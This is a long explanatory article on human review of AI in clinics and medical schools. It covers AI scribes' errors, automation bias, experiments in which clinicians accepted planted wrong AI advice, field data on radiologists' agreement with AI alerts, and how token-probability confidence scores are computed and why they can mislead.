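# Human oversight of AI in clinical care and health-professions education: confidence display, traceability and misplaced trust

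## What does human-in-the-loop oversight mean in clinics and health-professions schools?

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person reviews an AI output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. Clinics now depend on this oversight for ordinary work. Doctors use AI to transcribe speech, draft consultation notes and suggest diagnoses, and a clinician should check each output. Medical schools have begun to run the same software on recordings of students, with a teacher or the student checking the output.

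The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February and found that more than 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. They used it mostly for documentation and summaries. US adults are more open to AI in their care when a human checks its work. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 56% were open to AI taking notes at an appointment if a human does a final review, while 13% were open to AI doing it alone. For diagnosis, the figures were 47% and 3%.

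AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, describes the clinician's new role as AI reviewer, the "final filter" before an output reaches a patient. It adds that this arrangement assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, and that they do not always do so.

### From speech to a suggested diagnosis

In an imaginary follow-up visit to a heart clinic, a 60-year-old man says his chest feels tight on the stairs, lists his tablets, and mentions in passing that he had chemotherapy some years ago.

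The oldest tool that might be used to document this visit is automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text. The doctor dictates a note after the patient leaves. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* compared four workflows, including one in which the physician dictated into the record with Dragon Medical One and corrected errors in real time. Checking the text is fairly easy because the doctor has just composed and spoken every sentence.

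An ambient AI scribe records the consultation and drafts a note from it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps. A microphone captures the sound, and the device converts it to numbers. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) produces a transcript by picking a probable sequence of words, though more than one sequence often fits the sound. Further processing assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text, then writes the note from the transcript and instructions about format.

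Each step works only from the previous step's output, not from the visit itself. If the software attributes the doctor's question about arm pain to the patient, the note may report arm pain. If the doctor sees a swollen ankle but does not mention it aloud, the recording will not capture it.

Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe such a scribe in use at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, as part of Epic's record system. A phone serves as the microphone, and a draft appears in the chart 15 to 60 seconds after the recording ends. In use, the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reports no fun. After another patient described a history of cancer, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". Anyone reading the draft would notice the first two errors,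 but the third looks like a normal clinical instruction and appears where one might be expected, so a reader has to know the patient to recognise that it is wrong.

The human check comes after the AI drafts the note and before the clinician signs it. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that in Stanford's emergency department, Microsoft's DAX Copilot filled four sections of the note, and another section documented that the clinician had reviewed it. That entry shows that a review took place, but not how carefully the clinician read the note.

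One of the four sections at Stanford, the assessment and plan, already comes close to clinical decision support, which is software that offers a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment suggestion. Epic's scribe can also propose orders. Or the doctor may ask about the tight chest on OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature and had 703,265 active users in June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* If the answer is angina, the doctor has to judge whether that is true of this patient, which is harder than checking whether a note matches a conversation. And if the doctor works from a note that leaves out the tight chest, the suggestion rests on a faulty description.

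### The same chain in a school

Medical schools test clinical skills with the objective structured clinical examination, in which students move between timed stations and interview standardized patients, people trained to play a patient. Human raters then score the recordings against a rubric. *Physical Examination Identification in Medical Education Videos* calls this work labor intensive, which explains the interest in software that would transcribe the recordings and use the transcripts to produce feedback and a grade.

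Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, tested most of that route on 12 interviews between third-year students and standardized patients with chest pain. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro marked 55 history-taking items and 19 items on assessment, plan and counselling as present or absent, and wrote feedback for each student. A physician made the transcripts by hand and a second physician verified them, so the study did not test automated transcription. If a school automated that step too, the software could drop a student's question about heart disease in the family. The checklist item would then be marked absent, and she would unfairly lose a mark for a question she had asked.

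In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe a project at Yale in which students were the reviewers. A scribe from the company Abridge turned recordings of a May 2025 examination into notes. Of 104 first-year students, 47 volunteered to look at the AI's version and then revise the note they had already written. A teacher who reads such a revised note is assessing the student's checking as well as their writing.

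Few students have learned how to check. Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026), in *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, found no curriculum that teaches trainees to review and edit scribe output, beyond vendors' instructions for operating the product. They recommend that a faculty member cosign any AI-drafted content from a trainee, and that AI feedback stay separate from grades. (The scribe company Suki.AI is among their listed affiliations.)

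### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is what a user believes or reports about an AI system's reliability. Reliance is whether the user accepts, changes or rejects the system's output. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Most early research on it came from aviation and process control. A widely used definition describes the bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

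Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that medical students made more prescribing errors with faulty alerts than with no alerts. They asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe from lists of medicines in a simulated system, and planted one harmful prescription in every scenario. The researchers controlled the alerts, so the results concern how people respond to alerts, not how well a particular product works. Students missed the harmful prescription in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, and in 77.8% when alerts were switched on but none was raised for that drug. When a false alert appeared on a safe drug, they left the drug out in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts.

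Automation bias is only one possible cause of overreliance, though. A doctor may also accept a wrong suggestion because she would have made the same mistake alone. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) could separate the two in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In 2023 they had 223 dermatologists classify 24 sets of skin images, first unaided and then with AI advice that the researchers had made wrong for 5 of the sets. The final answer was wrong 625 times after wrong advice, but the dermatologist had begun with the right answer in only 82 of those cases. Without the unaided answers, all 625 errors would have looked like harm done by the AI.

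### One hundred cases

Suppose an AI system suggests a diagnosis in 100 cases and is right in 90. The clinician accepts 88 of the right suggestions and 6 of the wrong ones.

| | AI right (90 cases) | AI wrong (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts | 88 | 6 (overreliance) |
| Clinician rejects | 2 (underreliance) | 4 |

The clinician agrees with the AI in 94 of 100 cases, but that high agreement includes 6 of the AI's 10 errors, so the review misses 60% of them. The clinician also rejects 2 correct suggestions. Even if the clinician replaces all 4 rejected errors with the right diagnosis, the pair gets only 92 cases right, compared with 90 for the AI alone.

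An agreement rate cannot show what share of an AI's errors a clinician accepts. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the clinician agrees with it in 94. The clinician may have accepted all 90 right suggestions and 4 wrong ones, or 84 right suggestions and all 10 wrong ones, so the share of errors accepted could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A perfect reviewer would agree in exactly 90 cases, while someone who signs everything unread would agree in all 100. In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases and the reviewer agrees in a larger share *A*, the reviewer has accepted at least (*A* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of the errors, which here is 0.04/0.10, or 40%.

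The figure becomes even less useful as AI improves. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a hospital would need about 1,000 cases to find ten errors, and someone would have to identify those ten independently. This is why so many experiments plant errors. Researchers then know how many errors there are, but planted errors may be more frequent or easier to spot than natural ones. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* makes the same distinction in its measures, recording how often final answers match ChatGPT's but treating the acceptance of incorrect advice as the sign of harmful reliance.

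Schools face a similar problem. *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education* cites a grading system for students' notes that matched expert scores with 90% agreement. This figure measures the grader's performance, but it doesn't show whether a teacher who looked over the grades would find the other 10%.

Trust questionnaires are no better at measuring oversight, because a high trust score is compatible with both good and poor oversight. In the dermatology experiment, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far participants moved towards the advice. Dermatologists with more trust were more likely to correct a wrong first answer after good advice, but also more likely to give up a right answer after bad advice.

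Much of the literature measures attitudes. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, of which 16 were qualitative and four were cross-sectional surveys. A hospital can learn from such work what its staff want from a tool, but not how many errors they will catch. Clinicians' own certainty is not a reliable guide to this either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment with difficult eye cases in which clinicians' confidence rose with AI support even when a correct answer had changed to an incorrect one.

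### What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue on conceptual grounds that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce risk. Clinicians can usually edit or reject a draft, and surely most of them mean well. But clinics differ in how much time, knowledge and access to the evidence clinicians have, and in whether they have a reason to check the draft.

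Clinicians have little time to review notes because AI scribes are meant to save time. Kuhn cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care. If a doctor sees 16 patients in those hours, spending one extra minute reading each note uses up the whole saving.

Even unhurried readers can find only the errors they know enough to recognize. In 543 of the 625 failures after wrong advice, the dermatologist's own first answer was already wrong. People also tend to consult AI on the topics they know least about. TechTarget reports that about 70% of surgeons' questions to OpenEvidence concerned non-surgical topics. Students usually have limited knowledge of the material they are checking.

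Access to the evidence means being able to compare the output with what it is based on, which for a note is the conversation. The Amsterdam hospital deletes its recordings after a week, after which clinicians have to check the note from memory. AHRQ warns that they may remember less when they did not write the note, because people better retain what they have put into words themselves.

A reason to check is the easiest of these to overlook. The students in the prescribing experiment had a drug reference within the system and instructions to always check alerts against it. Most still missed the harmful drug when no alert appeared. Sterz and colleagues point out that attending to other tasks is a rational response to a system that is nearly always right, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Meijer and de Jong noticed a related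 habit in themselves. Senior doctors tend to sign a junior colleague's note after a quick scan, and the two found this unsafe with AI drafts.

Confidence displays are meant to give reviewers a reason to check an output, and traceability is meant to give them the evidence to check it against. A confidence score is a number or label showing how likely an output is to be right. Shown beside a doubtful drug name or an uncertain diagnosis, it should direct the reader's attention to that item. Traceability lets a reader follow a statement back to the audio, record or publication it rests on, and see who changed it. A link from "continue chemotherapy" to the patient's words would let the cardiologist check the statement in seconds.

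Confidence markings and source links apply only to text that is already in the draft. If the draft leaves out the patient's tight chest, there is no phrase to mark as doubtful and no link to follow. Kuhn cites a test of five commercial scribes on 14 simulated visits in which omissions made up 76.3% of the tools' errors.

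## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

In experiments with real clinicians, the share of AI errors they accepted ranged from about one in seven to well over half. The clinician in the hundred-case example, who accepted 6 of 10, was only an illustration. The experimental results vary partly because the tasks and people differed, and partly because researchers counted different things.

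### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wanted, consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

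Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

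Under the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for their reasoning as well as their final answer: up to three plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their top choice, and sensible next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. On the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

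These averages probably understate the gap between the groups on the flawed cases, because three of the six vignettes came with sound advice in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. Roughly 30% of participants never consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

The trial was small, though the difference was well above the 8 points that the researchers had designed it to detect. Training did not make these doctors immune. Whether it made them any less vulnerable is unknown, because no untrained doctors took part. (The same group has since tested a traffic-light signal as a remedy, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).)

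### Was it automation bias?

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap is between doctors given good advice and doctors given partly bad advice. Nobody knows how doctors without AI would have scored. The bad advice caused the whole gap if they would have scored 85%, but none of it if they would have scored 73%, in which case the doctors who received it only missed the help that the others got.

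Other trials give some idea of how the Pakistani doctors might have scored without AI, but they suggest different answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included a group without AI. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of such studies. If good advice helped the Pakistani doctors as little as that, most of the 14-point difference would be harm from bad advice. But they had AI training, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that LLM support may help more when doctors have had such training. The doctors and cases differed between the two trials, so the similarity of the 73.3% and 74% scores does not show that bad advice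 did no harm.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) supports the milder interpretation. In that chest X-ray experiment, clinicians did much worse when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but they were about as accurate with wrong AI advice as with no AI. The paper cautions that the cases an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, a concern that applies to every study of natural errors.

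Evidence of harm is stronger when researchers know how the same people, or similar ones, perform without advice. In the Australian prescribing experiment, students missed the harmful drug far more often when an alert system failed to flag it than when they had no alert system. The German dermatologists first answered without advice. On the images where Küper and colleagues then gave them wrong advice, the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 44%. Wrong advice can therefore make people less accurate than they were alone, but the dermatologists' loss of about 7 percentage points was much smaller than a comparison between good and bad advice would suggest.

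A separate objection is that bad information from any source might have had the same effect. A mistaken referral letter or an outdated textbook page may also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and that would not be automation bias. Answering this objection would require a group that received the same wrong advice from a human colleague; a group without AI would not be enough.

In 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and other physicians advice written by human experts on chest X-rays, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced diagnostic accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

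In a London simulation, 38 intensive care physicians prescribed for a mannequin with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). After each physician had decided whether to stop an unsafe AI recommendation, a researcher playing the bedside nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. The nurse succeeded only 5% of the time. This is a rougher comparison of human and AI influence, because the nurse spoke after the physicians had committed themselves and most of them had also resisted the AI. The result therefore may not show that doctors resist people more than machines, although the paper cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced decisions more than human advice did.

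The evidence does not fully support either interpretation. The Pakistani trial shows that trained doctors will follow plausible errors from ChatGPT even when they are free to ignore it. It does not show that they would have caught the same errors in a colleague's advice, and the label experiment suggests they might not have. The distinction matters for hospitals because warning doctors not to defer to computers will achieve little if the real difficulty is recognizing a plausible mistake.

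### Mammograms with a simulated AI

The usual benchmark for this kind of study is an older paper with more dramatic figures, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had made them up, and 12 of the 40 were wrong.

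In Sánchez, readers at every level of experience were wrong more often than right when the AI suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

Both figures in each pair come from readings with an AI suggestion on display, so the drop of 37 to 60 points again reflects both the loss of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. The task may also exaggerate the effect, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories differ by degree and a radiologist torn between two may reasonably let a second opinion decide. The AI's 30% error rate was far higher than anyone would want from a product in clinical use, yet most readers evidently did not become suspicious enough of its advice.

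A later experiment recorded where mammogram readers looked. When the AI had missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Their eyes also landed on the image less often and for less time. This suggests that they did more than reasonably use the AI to settle uncertain cases. They seem to have searched less because the AI had found nothing, which is the classic description of automation bias.

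The gap was smaller in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, where clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software suggested it and 40.0% when the software was wrong.

### Doctors who barely use the advice

Other experiments found nearly the opposite problem. Küper and colleagues told German dermatologists, who had an average of 15 years' experience, that an AI was about 80% accurate. The dermatologists rated each image on a slider from benign to malignant and could move the slider after seeing the AI's rating.

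The dermatologists rarely changed their answers in response to the AI. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%) and abandoned it in the other 82. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), leaving 1,245 wrong answers that the AI's advice could have corrected.

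Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. The AI was right on 19 of 24 images, so a dermatologist who had copied every rating would have scored 79%. Rejecting correct advice lowered accuracy much more than following wrong advice did in this study.

The scoring slightly overstates how often the dermatologists rejected the AI's advice. The researchers counted ratings between 41 and 60 as wrong for every image, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion was counted as rejecting the advice despite moving much closer to the right answer. The effect is probably small, because on average the dermatologists moved about a tenth of the distance between their own rating and the AI's.

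Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar reluctance with a real model making its own errors. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to diagnose chest X-rays from Stanford with and without probabilities from CheXpert, an academic model from 2019. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

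The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy did improve when they had access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

On average, the gains and losses from AI predictions cancelled out. The predictions improved radiologists' performance when the model was confident that a finding was absent and worsened it when the model was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but worsened the performance of those who were confident that a finding was absent.

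To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compare each radiologist with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to state in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The AI's output carries a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that output occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. An ideal reasoner multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. In logarithms, the model of a real radiologist is:

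log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

The ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1, where *b* is the weight a radiologist gives the AI and *d* is the weight she gives her own reading. In automation bias, *b* is larger than *d*, so she gives the AI too much weight relative to her own reading. The data showed the reverse, which the paper calls "automation neglect".

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% and sees an AI output with a likelihood ratio of 9. Her odds should rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. If *b* is 0.5, she treats the ratio as 3, the square root of 9, and her odds rise only to 0.75, a probability of 43%.

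AI advice sometimes made radiologists perform worse because they treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both opinions drew on the same image. Automation neglect, or giving the advice too little weight, cannot alone explain this harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction is still no worse off than before.

Suppose the radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 33%, or odds of 0.5. The AI is responding to the same shadow, so its output adds little new evidence. The correct likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which would raise her estimate to 43%. But she takes the ratio to be 9, gives it half weight as before, and multiplies her odds by 3, the square root of 9. This brings her estimate to 60%, and she diagnoses a disease that the evidence does not support. A radiologist can therefore give AI too little weight in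 general and still make an error by following it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, it is better to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That conclusion depends on how the radiologists in this study used CheXpert, but the finding about how people combine evidence will probably still hold when newer models replace it.

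### Lower trust, but half the errors accepted

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study that measured both trust and reliance. The study ran in August and September 2025 with 68 participants (59 registered nurses and 9 physicians). Each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation that the researchers had drafted with GPT-4 and, in 11 cases, deliberately made wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated it, and then learned whether it had been right.

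Participants rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than right ones on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and willingness to act. This suggests they had some sense of which recommendations were wrong before receiving any feedback. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also failed to accept about 16% of the right ones (112 of 680).

Overall, participants made the appropriate choice 66% of the time. Accepting all the advice would have been appropriate 48% of the time, so their judgement helped. But a hospital that looked only at the trust ratings would have seen people responding sensibly to bad advice and missed how often they followed it.

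The study's participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials. One group had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted its 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers changes the acceptance rate for wrong advice only slightly, to 52%. A more serious limitation is that participants never gave their own diagnosis, so the study cannot distinguish nurses who knew the advice was wrong but accepted it from nurses who had no way of knowing. Registered nurses do not usually diagnose such cases, and the researchers did not set out to test whether participants could.

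### Why the figures differ so much

The experiments with planted errors look like this side by side:

| Study | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Result after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 (30%) | Chose the wrong category in 55% to 80% of cases, depending on experience |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 clinicians, mostly nurses | 11 of 21 (52%) | Accepted it in 50% of cases |
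| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 (21%) | Gave up a right answer in 14% of cases |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive care physicians | 2 of 6 (33%) | Failed to stop it in 17% of cases |

Part of the spread comes from differences in how the studies count errors. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with the dermatologists' strong self-reliance, and suggest that specialists reading images may behave differently from nurses reading vignettes. But the dermatologists' 14% covers only cases they had first answered correctly. Measured as the nurses were, across all cases with wrong advice, the dermatologists did no better. Their final answer was wrong in 56% of these cases, including many they had already got wrong on their own.

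A hospital should therefore also be careful with either number. The 56% is the share of the AI's errors that would get past review, and the 14% is the share of clinicians' own correct answers that the AI would lead them to change to wrong ones.

How easy the errors were to notice probably explains much of the rest. The unsafe recommendations in the intensive care simulation were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. An intensive care doctor should recognize that at once, and eye-tracking suggests that the physicians did. They looked at the AI's screen more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but relied on what they already knew rather than going back to the patient's chart or monitor to investigate. A slightly wrong BI-RADS category or a plausible but wrong diagnosis in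 a vignette is much harder to notice.

The same physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. They knew nobody had tested the AI on patients in real time, and some of their success in stopping unsafe doses may reflect a general tendency to reject the AI's advice.

Expertise helps, though less reliably than one might hope. Very experienced radiologists withstood wrong mammogram suggestions better than beginners. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, but that cut both ways, because they also rejected more good advice. Accuracy improved by about the same small amount for dermatologists with more than five years' experience as for those with less. (Students and trainees are the subject of a later section.)

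The timing of the clinician's first answer may also matter. The two lowest figures in the table come from studies in which doctors recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's. In the nurse pilot, the recommendation was on the page from the start. No one varied the order within these experiments, so this is only a pattern across four studies that differ in many other ways.

The error rate is the hardest factor to judge. In these four studies the AI was wrong between 21% and 52% of the time, and higher error rates did not reliably make people more cautious. In the nurse pilot, 28 of 68 participants accepted the first wrong recommendation they saw. The acceptance rate over the whole series was higher, even though participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right. The cases differed, so this does not mean that feedback made participants more likely to accept wrong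 advice, but it clearly did not stop them from accepting it.

A good clinical product should err far less often than the AI in these experiments, and rarer errors may be harder to catch because reviewers would have less reason to check and less practice at finding mistakes. On the other hand, clinicians in an experiment may be less careful because they have no patient to harm and no reputation at stake. It isn't obvious which difference matters more, so the experimental figures are a poor guide to the rate on a ward.

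### What happens in hospitals

Fewer studies examine how clinicians respond to errors that arise in real practice. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of computer-read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a false computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. In 10%, they went on to prescribe unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

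*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of copying in a real-world trial. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison would not reveal a physician who accepted one wrong statement in fifty.

The largest body of field evidence concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists at a large US academic health system between 2012 and 2024. The health system introduced an AI tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The AI period includes 62,915 of the scans and 187 of the radiologists, and the remaining scans predate the tool.

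When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. The radiologist then signs a report that either diagnoses a clot or does not. Over the whole period the AI was in use, radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive findings and 97% of its negative ones.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of its negative findings throughout.

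Radiologists may have learned what happened to patients whose alerts they had dismissed, and realized that the AI was right more often than they had thought. Automation bias could explain the fall equally well, if they gradually stopped scrutinizing the alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals and liability rules may encourage doctors to go along with an alert, because missing a clot the software had flagged looks bad afterwards.

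The data cannot show whether the fall in rejections was an improvement, because nobody knows which alerts were right. If 88 of every 100 alerts show a real clot, radiologists who accept 70 miss at least 18 clots, and when they later accept 88 they may no longer be making errors. If only 70 are real, they may have made no errors at the start, and when they accept 88 they diagnose at least 18 clots that aren't there.

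The study's other results are not decisive. The share of scans with a clot diagnosis barely changed, from 10.11% before the AI to 10.25% after, and death rates stayed roughly the same. There could have been a modest number of additional false alarms, or of additional clots found, without a noticeable effect on either measure.

Radiologists rejected 15.4% of alerts at night and 18.5% during the day. They might defer more when tired, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

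Follow-up scans are the closest thing to a check on whether the radiologist or the AI was right. About 26 patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's alert. On the later scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. These patients were few and also unusual, since more than 96% of people in the study had no second scan within a month. A clot on the later scan may also have been new.

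Individual radiologists also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Even after five years, some rejected half of the alerts, while others accepted nearly all of them. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% to rejecting none. This is weak evidence that radiologists were deferring to the AI, because the typical radiologist in the AI period read only about five of these scans a month and so saw perhaps seven alerts a year.

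The software also logged how often radiologists hovered over the key image in an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI most, at 91%. Those who hovered least and those who hovered most both agreed about 81% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first of these two groups bypasses the tool and relies on its own reading, while the second examines the tool's evidence and finds reasons to reject it. The study reports only one average per radiologist, so it cannot show whether hovering declined as rejections fell, which would hint at automation bias.

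The most direct remedy would be for experts to re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the AI's output or the original report. The hospital could then track how often radiologists accepted real clots and how often they accepted false alarms. Radiologists who were learning would accept more of the real clots and still reject the false alarms, while radiologists who were deferring to the AI would accept more of both.

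Expert re-reading could not separate automation bias from fear of liability, since either would lead radiologists to accept more false alarms. To separate them, the hospital would need to record each radiologist's own reading before the alert appeared, as in the dermatology experiment. If a radiologist first saw no clot but reported one after the alert, the hospital could ask whether the alert had changed their mind or they had feared liability for ignoring it. Briefly delaying the alert on a random selection of scans would be enough to record a first impression. This need not disrupt the work much, because for the typical radiologist nearly all alerts already arrived after the scan was open.

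Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues hope to estimate whether the AI changed radiologists' skill at diagnosing clots or only their willingness to report them. They plan to use differences in when the sites adopted the tool, and the fact that patients are assigned to radiologists more or less by chance.

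## Where do confidence scores come from, and can they be believed?

A clinician who cannot examine every AI output closely has to choose which ones to check. A confidence score helps with that choice only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. Software can compute this score in several ways, and the meaning of 90% depends on the method.

### Probabilities inside the model

An LLM writes text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and then picks one. Many speech recognizers work in much the same way, but their probabilities also depend on the audio. These systems already compute the probabilities to produce the text, so a confidence score based on them takes almost no extra computation.

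A drug name or a diagnosis often takes several tokens, so the software has to combine their probabilities. One common method averages the logarithms and converts the result back:

confidence = exp[(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L) / *L*]

Here *p*₁ to *p*_L are the probabilities of the word's *L* parts, or tokens. Averaging prevents long words from scoring badly just because they have more tokens, but it can also hide important doubt. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, describe an LLM that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The model was very uncertain about the first of the name's five tokens, "Ant", but that token almost determined the rest, so the later ones had very high probabilities. The plain average of the five was 0.754, which is fairly high even though the diagnosis was wrong.

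Averaging logarithms helps only a little. Suppose the first token of a name has a probability of 0.2 and the other four have 0.98 each. The plain average is 0.82 and the logarithmic average is 0.71. Multiplying all five gives the probability of the whole name, which is only 0.18. This product reflects the doubt about the first token, but it would also be lower for longer names, even correct ones.

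A more basic problem is that these probabilities measure how predictable the text is, not whether it is true. "Continue chemotherapy" is a common phrase in medical notes, so a model can give it a high probability even in the notes of a patient whose chemotherapy ended years ago. A model may also split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", so each term gets a low score even though the combined probability of the diagnosis is high.

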